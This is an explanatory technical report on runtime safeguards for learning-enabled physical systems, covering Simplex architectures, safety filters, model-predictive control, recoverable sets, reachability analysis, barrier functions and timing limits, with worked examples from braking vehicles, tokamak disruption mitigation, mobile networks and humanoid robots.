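# Supervisory control and model-predictive control as runtime safeguards for learning-enabled systems

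## What a runtime safeguard does and what it consists of

A runtime safeguard is a layer of software, sometimes with its own hardware, that runs alongside a machine's controller and intervenes when the machine is on course for a serious failure. Engineers have built or proposed such safeguards for cars, aircraft, drones, mobile networks and fusion devices. Many of the controllers in these systems are now learned, which means that developers train a neural network on data instead of writing out the control law. A system is learning-enabled if at least one component that affects its actions was trained this way.

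In control engineering, the plant is the physical or technical process under control, and the nominal controller runs it in normal operation. A safeguard adds a monitor, which estimates whether the system is moving towards a critical state, one in which serious harm or loss of operation occurs or has become unavoidable. It also adds a supervisor, which uses the monitor's output to decide whether and how to intervene. Most designs also keep a simpler backup controller ready. It usually performs worse than the nominal controller, but engineers have good grounds to trust it.

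### Why proof in advance usually fails

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if someone could prove before deployment that a learned controller never leads its plant into a critical state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes the available methods, including sampling, which runs the system through many scenarios and looks for failures. Industry relies on sampling because it scales, but a finite number of runs cannot rule out a failure in an untested one. Sampling falls far short of what commercial aviation requires, where an "extremely improbable" failure means one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*), or one in about 114,000 years of flying.

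Other methods do give proofs. One is to search for a certificate, a mathematical function whose values show that the system stays within bounds, though finding one is often hard. Another is reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states. The computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives a good picture of where reachability stood in September 2026. It compares six tools on 12 standard problems in which a neural network controls a simulated plant. The safety or performance requirement holds in eight of the 12, and the best tool, the paper's own, certified six of those eight. In one of them, it took half a second to prove that a car keeps its prescribed distance when the vehicle in front brakes. But the controller there has five layers of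 20 units, the proof covers five seconds of driving, and each car's starting speed lies within a band of 0.2 m/s. No tool could handle the quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft with twelve state variables and a controller of three 64-unit layers. Networks that interpret camera images are orders of magnitude larger.

More computing power would not remove the whole difficulty, because a proof needs a statement to prove, and nobody knows how to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that safety often depends on how perception, planning and physical execution interact, so proving a property of one network in isolation may do little to show that the whole system is safe. They regard complete verification of realistic learned pipelines as out of reach.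 They also cite verification successes, including an emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). Where the state has few variables and sensors measure it directly, advance proof may well be the better option.

### What a trusted layer changes

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the alternative using the task of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if they isolate it so that it can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any, start a timer, and check the result in a single pass through the list. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the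 sorting in its place.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the plant, after executing the command, would still be in a state that the simple controller can handle. If so, the system accepts the command. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which have more than 25 years of service. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

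Engineers must therefore show that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly under the assumed faults. They must also justify the model of the plant that the check relies on, since the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine departs far enough from that model. None of this depends on the inner workings of the learned controller. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the safety proof therefore gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and developers can retrain it without repeating the proof. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also replace the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation.

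Zheng and colleagues describe the arrangement as a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller provides the capability, but it may act only while the safeguard's conditions hold. Hobbs and colleagues say that a runtime layer does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller underneath. With a poor controller, the backup would control the plant much of the time, and every intervention depends on sensors and forecasts that can also fail.

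### Where the idea and its names come from

The approach predates the current wave of machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade software in a plant that must keep running. Factories were keeping outdated programs because a faulty update could halt production. Running several computers and taking a majority vote did not help. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the vote cancelled the improvement, and if they upgraded the majority, one bug could bring down the whole system. Simplex runs a new controller alongside a trusted one, while a monitor selects which one controls the plant. Later researchers used a neural network as the new controller. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a 2026 survey, credits Phan and colleagues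 with one such design, the Neural Simplex Architecture.

The term runtime assurance became established in flight control. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. In this case, the nominal controller is the human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

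The term "safety filter" is more common in robotics. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define it as an automatic process that monitors a system during operation and modifies its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reserves "runtime assurance" for switching to a backup and "safety filter" for small changes to a command, whereas Hobbs and colleagues count both as runtime assurance.

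The term "supervisory control" is even more ambiguous, because two research traditions use it differently. In everyday control engineering, it means a layer above the ordinary controllers that selects which of them runs, or changes their targets and settings. It also names a mathematical theory of systems that jump between discrete states, which Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s. A factory machine, for instance, is idle, working or broken, and events such as "start", "finish" and "break down" move it from one state to another. A supervisor in this theory can forbid some events, such as a start, but not others, such as a breakdown. The theory gives the least restrictive set of prohibitions that still meets the specification. Runtime safeguards mostly belong to the engineering tradition, but the discrete theory is useful when a safeguard has several operating modes and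 its designers want to prove that no sequence of events leads to a dead end.

### One control cycle

In this example, a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight road, with an obstacle 60 m ahead in its lane. A learned controller chooses the vehicle's acceleration, and the brakes can slow the vehicle by at most 6 m/s². The state consists of the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The on-board computer repeats the following cycle ten times a second.

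1. Sensors measure the distance and the speed.
2. The learned controller receives these values and proposes a nominal command, say a gentle acceleration of 0.5 m/s².
3. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the result. One cycle later the vehicle would be about 58 m from the obstacle and moving at 20.05 m/s. The monitor then checks whether the brakes could still stop it from there.
4. The supervisor takes the result and decides. At 58 m there is room to stop, so it lets the command through. Had the check failed, it would have chosen a different command.
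5. The engine or the brakes carry out the command, the vehicle moves, and the next measurement starts the cycle again.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the safeguard as a function that takes the current state and the nominal controller's desired command and returns the actual command. It must first keep the state within the safety limits and, subject to that, should return a command as close as possible to the desired one.

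The monitor's check can require very little computation. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a filter that tests whether the next state lies in a region its designers certified beforehand. If it does, the nominal command goes through; if not, the backup controller's command replaces it. While the plant is running, the filter evaluates only a few functions and solves no optimisation problem. Speed matters because the machine and its surroundings keep changing while the computer is working, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI*. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m during a 0.1 s cycle.

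### Planning ahead with model-predictive control

Often one step of foresight is too little. Model-predictive control, or MPC, plans many steps ahead and needs a model, a horizon and a set of constraints. For the vehicle, with d for distance, v for speed, u for acceleration and Δt for the length of a cycle, the model is

next d = d − v Δt − ½ u Δt²  
next v = v + u Δt

The horizon is how far ahead the plan extends, for example five seconds, or 50 cycles. The constraints are that u may not fall below −6 m/s², v may not become negative and d must stay above zero. An optimiser searches within these limits for the sequence of 50 accelerations that scores best on some measure, such as staying near the desired speed without harsh braking. The controller applies only the first of the 50. A tenth of a second later, it measures the state again, moves the horizon forward and solves the problem again.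 This replanning allows MPC to work with an imperfect model, because each new measurement corrects the errors of the last prediction.

A plan with a finite horizon can satisfy every constraint and still make a later collision unavoidable. Suppose the plan extends only one second and the obstacle is 45 m away. Holding 20 m/s for that second violates no constraint, but it leaves the vehicle 25 m from the obstacle, too close for the brakes to stop it in time. Designers therefore usually require the plan to end in a state that is safe to remain in, such as standing still.

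MPC can have several roles in a safeguarded system. It can be the nominal controller, in which case it may need a safeguard itself, since Mehmood and colleagues list it with neural networks among the methods that work well in practice but are hard to verify in advance. It can also produce the monitor's forecast or compute the intervention. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that solve an MPC problem in every cycle to find a safe plan whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one.

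### Four ways to respond

A runtime safeguard needs a way to act on the plant, because an alarm alone would be little help to a vehicle two seconds from a collision. *Towards Safe World Models* requires both a backup and a condition for switching to it. The supervisor can respond in four ways, which differ in how much control they leave to the nominal controller.

A runtime safeguard can adjust the conditions under which the nominal controller works. In the vehicle, it might lower the target speed from 20 to 15 m/s or cap the permitted acceleration. The nominal controller still computes every command. Hobbs and colleagues call such devices reference and command governors and exclude them from their definition of runtime assurance. This report includes them because they act early, while mild measures are still enough.

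A runtime safeguard can correct a single command. For example, if the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the safeguard sends −2 m/s² to the brakes instead because that is the nearest value that keeps a safe stop possible.

A runtime safeguard can block a command before it takes effect. This suits discrete actions such as a lane change, which the vehicle can decline to make. Blocking is less clearly suited to continuous actions. If a vehicle is moving towards an obstacle at 20 m/s, blocking a command to accelerate does not stop it, so the designer has to specify what happens instead.

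Finally, the supervisor can temporarily replace the nominal controller with a backup, which in the vehicle may simply brake, until a condition for handing back control is met. Simplex works this way. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the responses: limiting individual actions for local problems, and handing over control fully when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

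Replacement is comparatively easy in a road vehicle because braking brings it to a standstill, which is harmless in most places. Replacement is harder in a tokamak, a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into nuclei and electrons, inside a ring-shaped chamber. Part of the field comes from a large electric current in the plasma itself. In a plasma disruption, the confinement collapses. Within milliseconds the plasma loses its heat to the chamber walls, and its current then dies away so abruptly that it puts large electromagnetic forces on the surrounding structure. In a large device, the heat and forces can cause serious damage. Operators can bring the current down in a controlled way, but that takes time, and the plasma can disrupt in the meantime.

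## Defining the critical state and the last moment to act

Operators can bring a plasma current down gently only if they start early enough, and the same is true of braking a vehicle. Before building a monitor, engineers have to decide which states the system must avoid and how early a response has to begin.

### From a hazard to a safe set

Engineers usually start with a hazard described in words, such as "the vehicle hits the obstacle", and translate it into limits on quantities that the system can measure or estimate. The safe set is the set of states that satisfy every limit. For the braking vehicle, the only limit is that the distance d to the obstacle must not fall below zero. A real design would add some clearance.

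Whether an event is critical can depend on the operating point, and the safe set can change when engineers rebuild part of the machine. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, will not need protection from every plasma disruption. In *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy*, Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues (2025) expect that heat from the plasma's magnetic energy will make protection mandatory only above a plasma current of 11 million amperes. Electromagnetic forces may require it from 8.4 million amperes. ITER's recent change of wall material from beryllium to tungsten relaxed some of the heat limits.

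A safeguard prevents only the failures that its designers wrote into the safe set. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a highway simulator. Their vehicle had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget, while the researchers injected faults into its high-level commands. A driving monitor built on the Simplex pattern checked for physical danger. It detected none of the mission faults, because its limits did not refer to checkpoints or fuel, and the vehicle completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also checked whether the mission was still feasible raised this to 73%. A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail its mission, so designers have to decide in advance whether the safeguard should treat that as a failure.

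### Why the supervisor guards a smaller set

The supervisor has to keep the system inside the recoverable set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system inside the safe set. A state can be in the safe set but not in the recoverable set, as when a vehicle has not yet hit anything but is already too close to stop. Hsu and colleagues use different terms. They call what this report calls the safe set the "constraint set", and use "safe set" for a region in which the system can remain safe indefinitely.

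The useful property of such a region is invariance. A set of states Ω is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some command leads to a next state that is also in it. With f for the model of the plant and π for the rule that picks the command, the condition is

f(x, π(x)) ∈ Ω for every x in Ω.

If Ω also contains no failure state, a system that starts in Ω can avoid failure forever. Invariance lets us verify this by checking one step at a time, since an infinite future can't be checked directly.

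The vehicle's safe set is not invariant, because at 1 m from the obstacle and 20 m/s, no command prevents a collision within the next tenth of a second. The recoverable set is invariant. Suppose the vehicle is on the edge of this set, 33.33 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. After one 0.1 s cycle of full braking, it is 31.36 m away and moving at 19.4 m/s. The stopping distance from 19.4 m/s is also 31.36 m, so the vehicle is still on the edge.

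Some invariant sets are easy to find but nearly useless. A stationary robot clear of any obstacle can stay safe indefinitely by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Designers therefore want the largest recoverable set they can justify.

The size of the recoverable set depends on what designers assume about the backup and the surroundings. If the road may be wet and the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m. A robust recoverable set must guarantee recovery under every condition within stated bounds, so it must allow the full 50 m. A probabilistic one allows a small probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troublesome for a car, because the most dangerous events on the road are rare and a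 statistical assessment can easily miss them. Either guarantee covers only the specified conditions, which in this example are a straight road, a stationary obstacle and brakes no worse than assumed.

### Computing the recoverable set

For the vehicle, a formula is enough. Braking at a constant rate b from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the recoverable set consists of all states with

d ≥ v²/(2b).

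At 20 m/s and 6 m/s², this rule gives 400/12, or 33.3 m. At 30 m/s it gives 75 m. Anyone can check such a closed-form rule by hand, and a computer can evaluate it almost instantly, but it is available only where the motion is simple. A curve, a moving obstacle or the option of steering would each complicate it.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the general method. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and an opponent, standing for wind, wear and errors in the model, tries to cause it. The designer first defines a margin g(x), which is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. For the vehicle, g is simply the distance d. The algorithm then works backwards in time with the rule

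V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) },

where u is the command and w the disturbance. In practice, it lays a grid over the possible states and starts by giving each grid point its present margin. For each point, it then tries every command, assumes the worst disturbance, looks up the value of the resulting state and keeps the best result. If that is lower than the point's own margin, it becomes the point's new value. The algorithm repeats this until the values stop changing.

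The final value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have under optimal control and the worst possible disturbance. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest possible recoverable set. Without disturbances, the vehicle's value is d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after an emergency stop, which is 26.7 m at the start of the example. For a vehicle 30 m away at the same speed, the calculated value starts at 30 m and turns negative only after the algorithm has worked back 23 cycles, because the collision is about 2.3 s away even under full braking. The value settles at −3.3 m.

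The grid makes the method hard to scale because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the vehicle's two variables need 10,000 points, six variables need a trillion (eight terabytes at eight bytes per point), and the twelve variables of the previous section's quadrotor would need 10²⁴. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Researchers have extended the method by splitting systems into smaller parts, starting from better initial guesses and building special hardware.

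A filter that uses V directly can also make the motion erratic. It leaves the nominal controller alone until the state reaches the edge of the set, then applies the full emergency response. If the nominal controller keeps pushing towards the edge, control can switch repeatedly between the nominal controller and the emergency response.

Control barrier functions give a smoother transition. A barrier function h(x) is zero or positive inside a chosen recoverable set and negative outside, and the rule limits how fast it may fall:

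dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h may fall quickly far from the edge of the set, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge. h is a barrier function only if, at every state in the set, some available command satisfies the inequality.

The leftover stopping distance h = d − v²/(2b) qualifies for the vehicle. Choosing α(h) = h, with time in seconds, turns the inequality into a cap on the acceleration:

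u ≤ b (h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, the acceleration cap is +2 m/s², so the learned controller's proposed 0.5 m/s² passes unchanged. At the same speed, the cap falls to −1 m/s² at 50 m, −4 m/s² at 40 m, and −6 m/s² at 33.3 m, which is full braking. The vehicle therefore starts to slow early and brakes harder as it gets closer. In systems with several commands, the filter selects the permitted combination closest to the proposed one. When the commands enter the model linearly, this is a small optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

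Using a barrier function is thus much easier than finding one. Engineers have derived barrier functions by hand, searched for them among polynomials and learned them from expert demonstrations, but Hsu and colleagues found that these methods work only for restricted classes of systems and scale badly. The value function V is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth, but computing it again requires an exponential amount of computation.

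A neural network can approximate V without a grid. The simplest approach is to train it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty when the system fails and no signal otherwise. Learning is slow because the signal is rare, and it requires a good simulator because the algorithm learns only from actual failures. Training on the continuous margin g works better, since near misses also provide information. Some of these methods need an explicit model of the plant, while others need only recorded or simulated sequences of states and commands.

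However, the network's output is only an estimate. If the true value of a state is −1 m and the network puts it at +1 m, the filter will accept a state from which the vehicle cannot stop in time. Such errors matter mostly near the edge of the safe set. Designers can add a margin for them, or verify the learned function before deployment, as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* does. They can also avoid computing the set. In each cycle, the monitor instead simulates the backup controller from the predicted next state and checks whether it reaches a terminal safe set, such as standing still, without a violation on the way. This method scales to larger systems, but with a poor backup controller it rejects many commands from which a better one could have recovered.

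### Adding the reaction delay

So far we have assumed that the brakes work instantly. In a real vehicle, they take effect some time after the situation changes. Suppose this delay is 0.5 s in the worst case, divided as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | up to 0.1 s until the next measurement, then 0.05 s to process it | 0.15 s | 3 m |
| Detection | the monitor recognises the danger | 0.10 s | 2 m |
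| Decision | the supervisor chooses to brake | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Actuation | the command travels and brake pressure builds up | 0.20 s | 4 m |

The vehicle covers 10 m in that time, so the last moment to act is no longer at 33.3 m but at 43.3 m. With τ for the reaction delay, the rule becomes

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b).

This assumes the vehicle holds its speed during the delay. If the learned controller is accelerating at 2 m/s², the vehicle reaches 21 m/s before the brakes respond, and the required distance rises to 47 m. A careful designer calculates the distance for the worst command the nominal controller could issue during the delay.

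Supervisors often wait for confirmation before they act, because a single noisy measurement can trigger a false alarm. In the example, waiting for two more measurements takes 0.2 s, during which the vehicle travels 4 m. The delay is acceptable if the designer allows for it by raising the threshold from 43.3 m to 47.3 m. If the monitor still raises its first alarm at 43.3 m, the vehicle has 4 m too little room to stop and hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s, or about 25 km/h.

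The general condition is that

lead time > reaction delay + time the response needs,

where the lead time runs from the monitor's warning to the event that would follow without intervention. The last term is easy to misread. Braking from 20 m/s takes 3.3 s, but the vehicle does not need 3.3 s of warning for it, because it approaches the obstacle more slowly as it brakes. What counts is how long before the expected collision the brakes must take hold. At a steady 20 m/s, 33.3 m corresponds to 1.67 s, and with the 0.5 s delay the vehicle needs 2.17 s of warning. At the start of the example, the obstacle is 60 m or 3 s away, so the supervisor has 0.83 s to spare. On the wet road with brakes of 4 m/s² it has nothing to spare, since 50 m of braking and 10 m of delay add up to exactly 60 m.

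### Sampling and worst-case delay

A computer that measures ten times a second may detect a change up to 0.1 s late. Measuring five times a second doubles the maximum delay and adds another 2 m to the required distance. Infrequent sampling can also miss a failure completely. A drone that moves 2 m per cycle can be in front of a thin wall at one time step and behind it at the next, so neither sampled position is inside the wall. Hsu and colleagues warn that a proof for discrete time steps does not automatically cover the moments between them.

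The recoverable set has to allow for the longest possible delay, not the average one. If the vehicle usually reacts within 0.5 s but sometimes needs 0.7 s, the threshold should be 47.3 m. Any stage can cause the extra delay. The decision stage, for example, takes longer when an optimiser misses its deadline, the design enforces a minimum time between controller switches or the supervisor consults a language model.

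*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) describes a safeguard on a fusion device that uses a neural network to turn sensor signals into a trigger command in less than 1 ms during operation. A designer could use that limit in the timing condition if it also holds for the slowest cycles. The limit covers only the electronics, and the physical response to the trigger takes additional time.

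### A delay test in a simulated mobile network

Mobile network operators are beginning to use learned models for tasks such as predicting radio conditions. If monitoring finds that a new model performs badly, the network has to return to an older one or to a conventional method. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, points out that the work items he reviewed from 3GPP, the mobile-network standards body, set no time limit for this correction. He divides the correction loop into observation, decision, command and actuation, and measures the effect of delaying only the command.

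Kumar's deliberately simple simulation models a single radio cell with two state variables, service shortfall and interference. The cell's behaviour changes when a new controller takes over. Kumar used reinforcement learning to train 150 candidate controllers of widely varying quality, and ran each one 20 times with different random noise. He compared three ways of introducing them. A hard cutover switches to the new controller at once and makes no correction afterwards. Threshold rollback returns to the trusted old controller when performance drops too far. Stability-gated blending mixes the two controllers' commands and reduces the new one's share when a measure of instability rises.

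With a hard cutover, the cumulative service shortfall averaged 47.02 "violation-steps". Without added delay, rollback lowered this to 20.53 and blending to 7.57. Adding delay reduced the advantage of blending.

| Added delay, in control steps | Shortfall with blending | Reduction compared with hard cutover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.57 | 83.9% |
| 5 | 34.97 | 25.6% |
| 10 | 41.26 | 12.3% |
| 40 | 44.38 | 5.6% |

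Most of the loss comes in the first five steps. Rollback does even worse, with a shortfall of 46.29 at five steps, hardly better than no correction. A plausible reason is that blending reduces the new controller's share gradually, whereas rollback is a single action that can come after most of the damage. Kumar attributes the small benefit that remains at long delays to protection early in the disturbance. Once conditions have settled, he finds no clear benefit from blending at delays of eight steps or more.

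The experiment doesn't give a time limit in milliseconds because the simulator's steps have no physical duration, and a five-step delay might be harmless in one network and far too long in another. It does show that the right correction can achieve almost nothing if it comes too late. Kumar also argues that tuning cannot replace a timing requirement, because more frequent monitoring adds signalling traffic and more sensitive thresholds add false alarms.

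### How far ahead the monitor has to look

The timing condition also sets a minimum for the monitor's forecast. Suppose the monitor predicts motion at a constant 20 m/s and raises an alarm if it finds a collision within the horizon. With a one-second horizon, the alarm comes 20 m before the collision point, which is much too late. The horizon must cover at least the 2.17 s of warning that the vehicle needs, or 22 cycles. A monitor that simulates the backup must continue the simulation until the vehicle stops, which is 3.83 s including the delay.

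Tsai and Hariri's monitor is the simpler kind. It rejects a proposed command if it predicts that continuing the command would cause a violation within H steps. They varied H and obtained these results.

| Horizon H, in steps | Missions completed | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.77 |
| 2 | 54% | 15.36 |
| 4 | 72% | 5.19 |
| 6 | 73% | 5.52 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.46 |

In this test, a monitor that looked further ahead intervened about a third as often, though one might expect it to intervene more. A late alarm probably leaves the vehicle in a bad position, from which the monitor has to intervene repeatedly. The benefit of looking further ahead levels off beyond four steps.

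Tsai and Hariri do not state how many runs each row is based on. Their main comparison used 108 runs per method, and the success rates in the horizon test are consistent with that number. If the same number applies, the jump from 54% to 72% is about twice the margin of error they report for similar rates, while the difference between 72% and 73% is a single run. The 108 runs come from only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they are less varied than 108 independent runs would be.

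The evidence on unnecessary interventions is much weaker. In runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of feasible commands at a horizon of one step, 8% at four, 11% at six and 2% at eight. All the mission success rates in that test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per horizon, so the rise and fall in false rejections could easily be chance. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps partly because of the false-rejection rate at that horizon, but only the success rates and fallback counts give that choice much support.

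A longer forecast cannot make up for a weak fallback controller. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed missions and found that the fallback had activated in every one. Of these, 24 involved a physical safety failure, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The monitor had checked whether the proposed command would lead to a violation, but it had no recoverable set for the fallback in use, meaning it did not check whether the fallback could still rescue the vehicle afterwards.

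### How much warning ITER needs

ITER's mitigation system fires pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon towards the plasma and shatters them just before they enter. The neon radiates the plasma's energy away, which spreads the heat. Published figures differ on how much warning the system needs. Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang (2019), in *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, gave the required warning as about 30 ms under the guidance of the time, and expected it to fall if the technology became faster. A presentation by Sabbagh (2023), *First Real-Time Application of Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting and Associated Research*, gave a figure of about 50 ms. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, used a 40 ms deadline to evaluate their predictors on data from three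 existing tokamaks.

Jachmich and colleagues reported the ITER team's latest design figure in October 2025: the system can inject its material within about 17 ms of receiving a trigger. An earlier public account by ITER gave about 12 ms between activation and the arrival of the fragments, which is also the time a pellet needs to fly six metres at 500 m/s. The 17 ms is not comparable with the 30 ms of 2019 because it covers only the last part of the chain. The lead time must also cover detecting the danger and deciding to fire. If ITER needed 40 ms in total, 23 ms would remain for those steps and any safety margin. The delay on EXL-50U suggests that computing need not take up much of that time.

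Like late braking, a late injection can still help. Jachmich and colleagues plan some injections for after the plasma has lost its heat, when an injection can still control how fast the current decays and limit the damage from the plasma's magnetic energy.

Preventing a disruption requires far more warning than softening it. *Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (de Vries, Pautasso and colleagues, 2016) defines the trigger as the decision that control actions can no longer prevent a disruption. This implies two recoverable sets, a smaller one from which the plasma controller can still avoid the disruption and a larger one from which the pellets can still limit the damage. ITER's interlock, the separate system that protects the machine, has a similar arrangement. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection in ITER's interlock*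 (García Siguero, 2026) explains that the interlock's hardwired logic can end a plasma pulse very quickly but puts large loads on the structure. The emergency function therefore gives the ordinary control system a limited period to reduce the plasma's energy gently before the hardwired logic must act.

There may not be enough time for the gentler option, a controlled ramp-down. Koshizuka and Yaguchi note that the warning signs of a locked mode, a magnetic disturbance that has stopped rotating with the plasma, may develop over tens of milliseconds, whereas a build-up of impurities can take hundreds. An alarm 60 ms ahead would meet a 40 ms deadline for the pellets but might be too late for a ramp-down. Meeting even the shorter deadline requires a predictor that works on a machine with almost no disruption data of its own. *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities* (Loarte, de Vries and colleagues,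 May 2025) still listed disruption detectors and predictors that transfer between tokamaks among the research that ITER requires.

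## Forecasting the approach to a critical state

Most monitors, whether they protect a tokamak or a braking vehicle, compute a score many times a second and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in what the score forecasts.

### What a monitor can forecast

The most direct method is to simulate the system forward with a model and look for a violation. The vehicle's monitor does this when it predicts the next position and checks the stopping distance. This method requires no record of past failures, and it shows when the violation would occur. But the simulation includes only what the designers modeled or the sensors detected, so it leaves out a child hidden behind a parked van. Errors also grow with the prediction horizon. A speed estimate that is 0.5 m/s too low puts the predicted position off by 5 cm after one cycle and 2.5 m after five seconds.

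Other monitors use past runs to estimate how likely the present situation is to end in failure. They need no equations of motion, so they are attractive for plasmas and for robots that touch things, where accurate models are hard to build or too slow to run. But they need examples of failure, which are scarce in any machine that works well, and their estimates are unreliable in situations the past runs did not include.

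A monitor can also check only whether its input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the learned component's training data. In one common technique, a network learns to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. It imitates the second network closely on familiar inputs and poorly on others, so its error measures novelty. This method requires no examples of failure, but it detects novelty rather than danger. For example, snow on the fields beside a dry road is new to a vehicle trained in summer, but harmless. A parked car 30 m ahead on a clear road is a familiar sight, but a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s can no longer stop in time.

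Finally, a monitor can check during operation whether a mathematical certificate still holds. For the vehicle, the leftover stopping distance d − v²/(2b) should stay constant under full braking. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, this distance falls by 0.66 m in the first cycle, and with accurate sensors the monitor can detect immediately that the guarantee no longer applies. The check covers only the states that the system actually visits, so it cannot detect weak brakes until the vehicle brakes.

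### Can a humanoid robot still catch itself?

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, built a monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints. The robot's backup controller only keeps it balanced. A neural network uses 69 state variables to estimate whether this controller could bring the robot to an upright standstill within three seconds. In effect, the network approximates the recoverable set for that backup controller.

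Useful training data is hard to collect because runs from ordinary starting positions rarely reach the edge of the recoverable set. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a second controller to push the simulated robot into states where the monitor was uncertain but recovery was not clearly hopeless. They ran the backup from those states, added the results to the data and retrained. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that the monitor identified correctly rose from 67% to 89% in a test with unfamiliar pushes. In operation, the supervisor switches to the backup if the network predicts a poor outcome or if the state is too unfamiliar.

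The next test pushed a walking robot in simulation, with 4,096 trials at each level of severity. A repeat of the test used a degraded walking controller with heavy sensor noise and blackouts.

| Walking controller | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.10 s | 0.63% | 0.44% | 2.8% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.21% | 8.94% | 20.2% |
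| Degraded | none | 35.01% | 10.55% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.75% | 20.75% | 94.8% |

With the healthy controller and the hardest pushes, switching prevented about a quarter of the falls. The supervisor switched in 20% of trials, although only 12% would have ended in a fall, so at least 40% of the switches were probably unnecessary. Switching helped more with the degraded controller, but it interrupted the walk in more than 90% of trials.

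Under the hardest pushes, an average of 0.58 s passed between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground, though the shortest lead time may be much less. The confident prediction also requires a far higher score than the one that triggers the switch. By then the robot will probably fall, and the remaining half-second is useful mainly for softening the landing. All these numbers come from simulation. The researchers also ran the monitor on a real G1 but give no fall rates for it, and they acknowledge that they have not calibrated the network's outputs.

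### Cautious estimates from few data

A monitor that treats probabilities estimated from little data as exact can badly underestimate a rare risk. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* by learning ranges of probabilities. Their interval hidden Markov model divides the possible situations into a finite number of states that the monitor cannot observe directly, and gives each transition between states a lower and an upper bound on its probability.

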